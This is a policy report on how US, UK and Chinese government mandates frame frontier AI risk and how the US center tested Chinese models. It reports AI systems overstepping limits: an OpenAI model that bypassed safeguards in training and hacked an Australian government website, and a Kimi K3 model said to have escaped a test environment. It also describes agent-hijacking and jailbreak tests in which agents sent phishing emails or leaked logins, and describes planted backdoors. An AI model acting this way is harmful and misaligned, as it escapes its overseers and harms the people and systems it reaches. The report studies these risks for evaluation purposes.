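# National-security framings of frontier AI risk in US, UK and Chinese government evaluation mandates

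## Three governments and the risks they assess

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, answer difficult scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023, governments have begun to examine them for abilities that could do serious damage. Some have set up public bodies to run tests, and some have published guidance on what developers should look for themselves. An evaluation mandate is the official text that sets out which harms count, and to whom, and the American, British and Chinese mandates differ.

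The three governments started from a shared view of the risks, agreed at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, lists China, the United Kingdom and the United States among the 28 countries represented, along with the European Union. The countries agreed that frontier models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which might come about through "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that the models might amplify disinformation.

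The delegations wrote of AI that is safe "for the good of all" and of risks that are "inherently international in nature". This humanity-wide framing defines a risk by the harm it does to people, whatever their nationality. But the delegations also allowed each country to classify risks differently, according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and all three governments have since done so.

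### What a government evaluation involves

A developer may let a government team test a model before release, usually under a voluntary agreement, or the team may test it after release. Early access is more useful because the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models both before and after release. It has also run at least one joint pre-release evaluation with its American counterpart, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the American team.

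A government may have to wait for a foreign developer to release a model before testing it. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and test the model without asking. According to NIST, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, in April 2026.

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. Evaluators might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw or correct a faulty laboratory protocol, then compare the result with what a person could do using ordinary tools. UK AISI also studies whether AI systems can conduct AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control.

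In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get round a model's refusals, as a determined criminal would. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords debate from June 2026 in which a peer said that UK AISI had found ways past the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their public launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

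A frontier model can do a vast number of things and a good test takes expert time to build, so a testing body needs a list of abilities to test for, which comes from its mandate. CAISI's mandate directs its staff to focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. This gives them much more reason to test whether a model can help with nerve agents than whether lonely people become dependent on a chatbot. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China's AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework) does include emotional dependence.

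The mandates' wording leaves evaluators some discretion, because officials often introduce their lists of risks with "such as", and staff can continue old work under a new text. When the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the American center's name in 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as more or less unchanged. Still, no official has a clear duty to measure a harm that no mandate mentions.

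### Whom a mandate protects

Every mandate is meant to protect someone or something, which security scholars call the referent object. It may be a state, its citizens, its social order or humanity. In a national-security framing, officials define a risk by the threat it poses to a particular state and its people.

Suppose a group in one country uses an AI model to help engineer a more contagious virus. The outbreak kills two million people in the surrounding region, while a more distant country closes its borders early and loses 3,000. An evaluator in the distant country would identify the same hazard, a model that helps people make a pathogen, under both a humanity-wide and a national-security framing. But the evaluator would count 2,003,000 deaths under the first framing and 3,000 under the second, plus any effects of the deaths abroad on the country's trade, troops and allies. A government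 whose first concern is social order would also count the rumors and the runs on food shops.

The difference in framing often doesn't matter when governments all test whether models can help with pathogens, since the laboratory questions would be much the same. It begins to matter when a virus would probably never leave a distant region, or when evaluators find a weakness in a model and have to decide whether to tell other governments.

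The cause of a harm is different from the thing being protected, though the two are easy to confuse. Misuse is harm that a person or state does with the help of an AI system, for example by making a virus. In an accident, nobody intends harm and people remain in charge, but the system fails, as when hospital software recommends the wrong dose. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse.

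A recent incident comes close to that last definition. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The model acted outside human direction, but whether this was loss of control in the full sense depends on how easily OpenAI could have shut it down. An American evaluator with a strictly national mandate would also have to decide whether that mandate covered an American company's model hacking an Australian website.

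Loss of control often comes up in arguments about the survival of humanity, but British policy shows that it can also be framed as a national risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and does so in a plan to protect the UK's own hospitals and utilities. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), accepted that no country could meet these challenges alone, and then named the safety of the British public as his "non-negotiable priority".

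How severe a harm must be for a government to assess it is a separate question from whom the government aims to protect. A government can protect only its own citizens and still include less severe harms. The technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to the UK Parliament that listed fraud alongside chemical and biological weapons. A government could also aim to protect all of humanity but consider only catastrophic harms.

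### Two testing bodies and a guidance document

CAISI and UK AISI employ people who run tests, whereas the Framework is a non-binding document with no staff or budget. Other Chinese rules do bind developers on some of the same points.

This affects how much an omission by any of the three can prove. When UK AISI omits a harm, another part of the British government may be handling it. Kyle told Parliament, for example, that his department dealt with bias and discrimination through other programs. An omission from the Framework is more telling because the Framework aims to cover AI risk as a whole, but an inclusion is less telling because no one is required to test for the harm.

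CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Joe Biden, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* recounts. President Donald Trump repealed that order. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mandate through the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order covers the same technologies as before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

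NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with companies and unclassified evaluations. As of late June 2026, the center had no statute of its own. A House committee had just voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

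That is about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press called the center "tiny" and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be too broad. NIST issued a guide to handling incidents in training and evaluation under the center's new name, so the center may have stopped publishing only reports on particular models, which Congress had asked about in August.

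Control of the staff was shifting too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. In October The Information, a news site, had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Such a move matters because whoever directs the staff can change what they test without rewriting the mandate.

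UK AISI has far more money. This research organization inside the British government has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent has been the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though that may have changed, because ministers appear to have reorganized the departments by October 2026. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. In October 2026 the government also announced a further £120 million for the institute, The Straits Times reported.

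UK AISI lacks authority over model releases. Narayan told a UK parliamentary committee that the institute complements regulators and offers them a deeper understanding of models before deployment. The peer who raised the Anthropic tests argued that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable, and that ministers should legislate to let the institute delay or prevent a dangerous launch.

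TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, issued version 1.0 of the Chinese text in September 2024. A year later, TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the country's computer emergency response center, released version 2.0. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which Sheehan and Singer, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Specialists from universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also contributed.

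Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, including politically sensitive content, falling demand for labor, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. The drafters matched specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for a system of AI safety assessment. A growing number of organizations in China already run such assessments, though Sheehan and Singer judge that the country lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

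They compare the Framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which also has no legal force, and expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Events so far support that expectation. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards that would put it into practice, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee was inviting organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

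## How the United States defined AI risk in June 2025

CAISI's mandate is a press statement, about a page long, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued on 3 June 2025. It gives the center six tasks. Because Congress did not write it, a later secretary could replace it with another press statement.

### Whom the six tasks protect

Lutnick wrote that AI could enhance "U.S. economic and national security". In his statement, he mentioned people outside the United States only as adversaries, makers of foreign systems, or governments that might regulate American products. He did not always say whom a task protects, so some entries in this table are inferences from his wording.

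| Task in the Commerce Department statement | Who is protected | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Companies and people who build or use AI | Attackers, whom Lutnick did not name |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | The United States | Anyone who might use a model in an attack |
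| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | America's lead in AI | Rival states and their companies |
| Assess security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | Users of those systems, presumably American ones | Adversary governments and developers |
| Work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on tests | The United States | The same threats as in the other tasks |
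| Represent US interests abroad on regulation and standards | American AI companies | Foreign governments, including allies |

The second task is closest to what most people would expect a testing body to do. Lutnick did not specify an attacker. A hostile state, a terrorist group or a lone American could use a model to plan a chemical attack, and an evaluator could run the same test for all of them. The wording could also cover a threat from the model itself, because Lutnick wrote of capabilities that "may pose risks to national security" without saying who would use them.

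The third and fourth tasks focus on where a system comes from. The fourth covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer plants in a system and can trigger later. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound software for most customers but insert a flaw whenever it detected that it was working for a power company. "Malign foreign influence" is vaguer. It could cover a chatbot that repeats a foreign government's account of a war to American students.

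The third task can apply even when nobody is in danger. For example, if the center found that banks in Brazil were switching from American models to Chinese ones, the finding would fall within the mandate because American companies were losing business.

The sixth task could put the center in an awkward position, because its staff measure how dangerous American models are and also have to guard against foreign rules on those models. If they found that an American model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a European regulator might cite that finding in support of a stricter law. Lutnick asked them to oppose only "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation, so they could accept such a law, but he did not say how to decide whether a rule is necessary.

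### What makes a risk demonstrable

Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", but in ordinary English a risk is demonstrable if someone can show that it exists, even if it has not yet caused harm.

Lutnick's own examples fit the lower bar better. They include biosecurity, and the evidence on biological weapons was tentative in mid-2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recounts that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that it could help novices produce such weapons. His choice of biosecurity suggests that he did not want the center to wait for an attack. A month later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described national security risks that the most powerful systems "may pose"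 in "the near future".

It is less clear whether the mandate covers risks that no current model can produce. Suppose the center's staff worry that a model two years from now could secretly sabotage the people overseeing it. They would start building a test for this now if they read "demonstrable" loosely. Under a strict reading, they would wait until a model did something of the kind in a test, and because a good test takes time to build, developers could release the dangerous model first.

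The risks that evaluators can demonstrate also change over time. Loss of control was mostly a forecast in June 2025. By August 2026, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was citing a researcher's report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Lutnick's wording had not changed, but an evaluator who wanted to test for such behavior in 2026 could much more easily have called it demonstrable.

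Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", which left room for other risks, and the administration added radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives in the Action Plan. But all three of his examples are ways to attack a country, and staff would probably refer to them when deciding what else to include. A test on stealing nuclear material, for example, would be easy to justify.

Lutnick limited the second task to national security, which excludes far more than the word "demonstrable" does. This limit weakens the case for including everyday harms, even those that are easy to demonstrate. For example, an evaluator could test a hiring model for discrimination by submitting 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the rejections, but that test falls outside the task.

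### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had a wider remit. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, published its strategy in May 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sets out the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute was to advance that science, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on AI safety. According to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), it would work on a "spectrum of risks", including those to national security, public safety and individual rights.

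Raimondo also planned an international network of safety institutes to promote trustworthy AI "for people around the world", which came close to a humanity-wide framing. But she had national aims too, and wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI.

Lutnick left much of the center's structure and work unchanged. It stayed inside NIST, continued to test advanced models and write guidelines, and still relied on developers' consent. But national security, one of the three kinds of risk in the 2024 strategy, became the main one.

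He dropped public safety and individual rights as separate reasons to test a model. He left out the network of institutes and the strategy's commitment to work with civil society, and removed "safety" from the center's name. The new name may have been a late choice, because five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were planning a name that kept "safety". According to one source who had seen an early draft of the press release, it gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement.

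Lutnick's main additions were tasks concerning other countries: looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, resisting foreign regulation and securing "U.S. dominance" of international standards. None of these tasks appeared in the department's summary of the 2024 strategy.

Staff may have continued some of the work that Lutnick left out. According to Khanna, the center and UK AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the center was still cooperating with at least one foreign institute after the text calling for such cooperation was no longer in effect.

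### National security before Trump

The institute had already moved toward national security under Biden. On 24 October 2024 he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave the institute several jobs. One, due by the following April, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, according to Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024).

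Some of Lutnick's phrasing comes from this memorandum. The Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) quotes a section that makes the Commerce Department the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for "voluntary unclassified" testing. Lutnick gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation almost the same role. The limit to unclassified work suits a civilian agency that deals with companies, and it leaves tests that rely on secret information, such as details of nuclear weapons, to other parts of government.

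Four weeks after the memorandum, the institute set up an interagency group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members, which included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They planned joint tests on nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Their aims included maintaining American leadership and stopping adversaries from "misusing American innovation to undermine national security".

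That aim was consistent with Lutnick's statement. He kept TRAINS running, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

Biden's officials, however, pursued national security alongside other goals. TRAINS also covered public safety, and NIST announced it just before the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco. The law firm Fenwick noted that the memorandum asked the institute for guidance on societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. Divyansh Kaushik, a national security specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security".

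### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick complained in his statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, then wrote in the next sentence that the center would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

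The two sentences are compatible if Lutnick meant that Biden's officials had used national security as a pretext for controlling what AI systems say, and that the center would now deal only with real threats. He gave no example of the censorship he had in mind, but the Action Plan may indicate what he meant. It calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, and for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias".

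But the new mandate also involves judging what AI systems say. Staff cannot assess "malign foreign influence" without looking at a model's political answers, and the Action Plan has the center test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The plan includes no equivalent test of American models. The administration treated Washington's influence over a model's answers as censorship, but saw the same influence from Beijing as a security threat. There is a case for the distinction, since a foreign government might use a popular chatbot to mislead Americans in a crisis. Officials must still decide which political content is dangerous, though, which is close to what Lutnick had complained about.

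Lutnick's definition of national security isn't obviously narrower than Biden's. He removed some subjects but added market competition and foreign regulation, neither of which has to involve an attack.

### The Action Plan's instructions

The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025 to set out how the United States could achieve "global dominance" in AI. It recommends more than a dozen actions for CAISI. The central one is to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, working with the developers and agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

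The plan gives a reason Lutnick had not mentioned for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing an American model therefore helps officials prepare for a hostile state with a similar one, even if the American developer guards its own model perfectly.

Other recommendations would have the center work more closely with the intelligence agencies. It would help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects, advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, and help set technical standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by foreign governments. It would also look for backdoors in foreign systems used in critical infrastructure. Its more routine work would include helping federal agencies run their own evaluations and bringing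 them together with researchers at least twice a year.

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in its passage on research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, would lead a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (the study of why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within the limits that people set), and robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The officials justified the program on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, "where lives are at stake".

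Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want much of the same work. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the research proposals as useful for frontier AI security. But a program's purpose affects what its managers fund. A program designed to make AI dependable for the military might never study shutdown avoidance in commercial models. The plan's section on national security risks does not list loss of control.

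In the introduction, its signatories did promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but they did not assign that monitoring to CAISI or any other agency. The promise counts against a strict reading of "demonstrable", because nobody can demonstrate an unforeseen risk.

### The agreements of May 2026

The mandate then shaped the center's agreements with developers. The center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under Biden, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

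NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a normal version of a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the evaluator learns that the refusals work but not how much the model knows. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a criminal could learn by getting past the refusals, or what a foreign spy service could do with a stolen copy.

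The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick had described eleven months earlier. Evaluators from other agencies can take part.

Microsoft described the purpose of its agreement more broadly than NIST did. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke of national security "and large-scale public safety risks" and mentioned criminal misuse of AI. Public safety had been one of the three kinds of risk in the 2024 strategy. Crampton's remark suggests that some tests may still address it, though a company's description of a deal is weak evidence of what a government team does. The agreements themselves might show what the tests cover, but Khanna cited reports that the center had removed documentation about them.

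### Continuity or narrowing

Many observers in June 2025 thought that little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). CIO Dive reported that technology trade groups also responded favorably. Its reporter asked the Commerce Department how the old and new bodies differed and got no immediate answer. Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), expected the new body to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential but also to continue working on safety and vulnerabilities.

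Others thought the institute's purpose had changed. Carvao (2025), in a second piece published a month after the announcement, described a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported a turn toward national security and deregulation.

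The Federation of American Scientists' memo offers some indirect support for this second view. Its author, a policy fellow, praised the center's evaluations as rigorous but proposed a larger body with a "clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks". That body would test models for deception and power-seeking, and would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with the $10 million the center then received. Much of the memo is about money, secure computing and legal powers, so it may show only that the center was too small for the job.

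Carson's view fits the center's methods, since its staff still test models with developers' consent and work with many of the same agencies. Carvao's view fits the text better, because the text omits public safety and individual rights. But he overstated the contrast with the past, since much of the security work began under Biden.

It is harder to establish whether the narrower text changed the tests, because NIST did not say how many of its 40 evaluations dealt with weapons, cyberattacks or other subjects. In late June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

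## How the US center tested Chinese AI models

CAISI's published tests of Chinese models show more clearly how its staff applied the mandate. On 30 September 2025, about four months after Lutnick's statement, they released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had made international news early that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. The staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic.

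CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI described its findings as preliminary, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### From the mandate to the measurements

The capability, cost and adoption measures follow from the mandate's task on foreign AI and international competition. On capability, the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench and V3.1 solved 40.0%, according to scores CAISI published that December. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American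 model led by only about one point.

NIST presented DeepSeek's low hacking score as a shortcoming, which makes sense only if the purpose is to compare rival products. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks could find the score reassuring, since it means the model would be less useful to a criminal.

NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's models to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes far more before reaching an answer. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, which helps officials estimate how many users a security flaw might affect.

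The other measures come from the task on security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. One tested how vulnerable agents were to hijacking. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as an email account, to carry out a job. According to CAISI, a hijacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, to make it follow them instead of its user's request. CAISI ran these attacks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over login details.

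Daily Security Review reports that attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails 48% of the time. This suggests that the failures were common, which the ratio of 12 alone does not show.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This test concerns misuse, so it also fits the mandate's task on national security risks. NIST's key findings do not mention backdoors, although Lutnick had named them in the mandate.

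### How the political-narrative test worked

The last measure was how often a model repeated the Chinese government's claims. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported in July that the State and Commerce Departments were already asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

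For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, Daily Security Review reported. The models gave free-form answers, and evaluators checked each one against a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. CAISI later defined the score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question.

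Suppose a question is about the 2016 ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea, and the evaluators have listed four talking points, including the claim that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. A model that repeats one of them scores 25% on that question. The evaluators then average the scores across all questions.

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions, and published the results in December. That model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and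 very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Chinese speakers, most of whom live outside the United States, therefore get the most slanted answers. An evaluator concerned with people everywhere would give the most weight to the Chinese-language score. The English score, which was much lower, would matter more to an evaluator concerned only with American users.

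The results depend heavily on who wrote the list of narratives and who judged the answers, and NIST identified neither in its summary. CAISI has used AI models as graders in other tests, and an American model might overlook a slanted answer that it would have given itself. CAISI called its December results a measure of censorship, but unless the evaluators also counted omissions, a model that declined every question could score zero because it would repeat no talking points.

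CAISI found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. *China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) supports this finding with independent data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, which show that R1-0528 had the strictest political controls of any version DeepSeek had released up to then. R1-0528 was also the most secure of DeepSeek's models against hijacking.

### A matching test for American narratives

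CAISI asked American models the same questions, but only to measure how often they repeated Beijing's claims. A matching test of US government claims would begin with 190 questions on American history, politics and foreign relations. Its designers would collect claims from White House and State Department statements and keep those that independent historians consider inaccurate or misleading. They might include the Bush administration's claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons.

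Evaluators would then question GPT-5 and Opus 4 in English and another language, such as Arabic, and count the claims each model repeated without correction. They could compare the results with those from DeepSeek and a European model. A panel from several countries would need to approve the list of claims, since a list written by Chinese officials would raise the same suspicion as an American list of Chinese narratives.

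The American models might well score low, because they train partly on the American press, which often disputes Washington's claims. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes Chinese rules meant to keep what models say about China in line with official rhetoric. A low score for the American models would strengthen CAISI's case, because it would suggest that state control, rather than the choice of questions, explains the difference.

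Outside researchers have designed more even-handed tests. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* gave American and Chinese models the same foreign-policy scenarios. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news and asked them of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, which produced 7,200 answers. They checked the answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility toward the United States, so their test would still miss pro-US bias.

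### Later evaluations and changes in method

CAISI published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of July 2026.

| Model and developer | Published | What evaluators measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Capability, political narratives, downloads | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models |
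| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed results on security |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Cyber capability and safeguards, jointly with UK AISI | Well behind the best American models; completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |

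The July evaluations appeared after White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

CAISI's method changed enough between these reports that their scores are not comparable. For V4 Pro, CAISI combined 16 benchmarks into one measure of ability, using a technique for scoring school exams. The technique gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

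Converted to a larger scale, V4 Pro's score was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. The eight-month estimate comes from comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5, an older model of similar ability.

To choose an American model for the cost comparison, CAISI ruled out those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. V4 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

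CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more demanding hijacking test. CAISI staff tried 31 public attacks, with four malicious goals and three ways of delivering the instructions, and picked the strongest attack on each model in a trial run. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then developed new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models.

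GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI staff used a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored these answers on compliance and detail, so a detailed but wrong answer would still have counted against the model.

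CAISI reported no political-narrative results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, although its mandate had not changed. Its staff may have run the test privately or given it a lower priority.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders. The two institutes did not report testing whether Kimi K3 could evade human control.

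### Whether the comparisons were fair

NIST's CAISI compared DeepSeek's best model with the best American one, which suits a report on international competition. A company that wants to run a model on its own servers needs a comparison with American open-weight models, and gpt-oss was the only one among the four American models CAISI tested. DeepSeek V3.1 outscored gpt-oss on six of the eight capability benchmarks CAISI published in December and lost only on the two cyber benchmarks.

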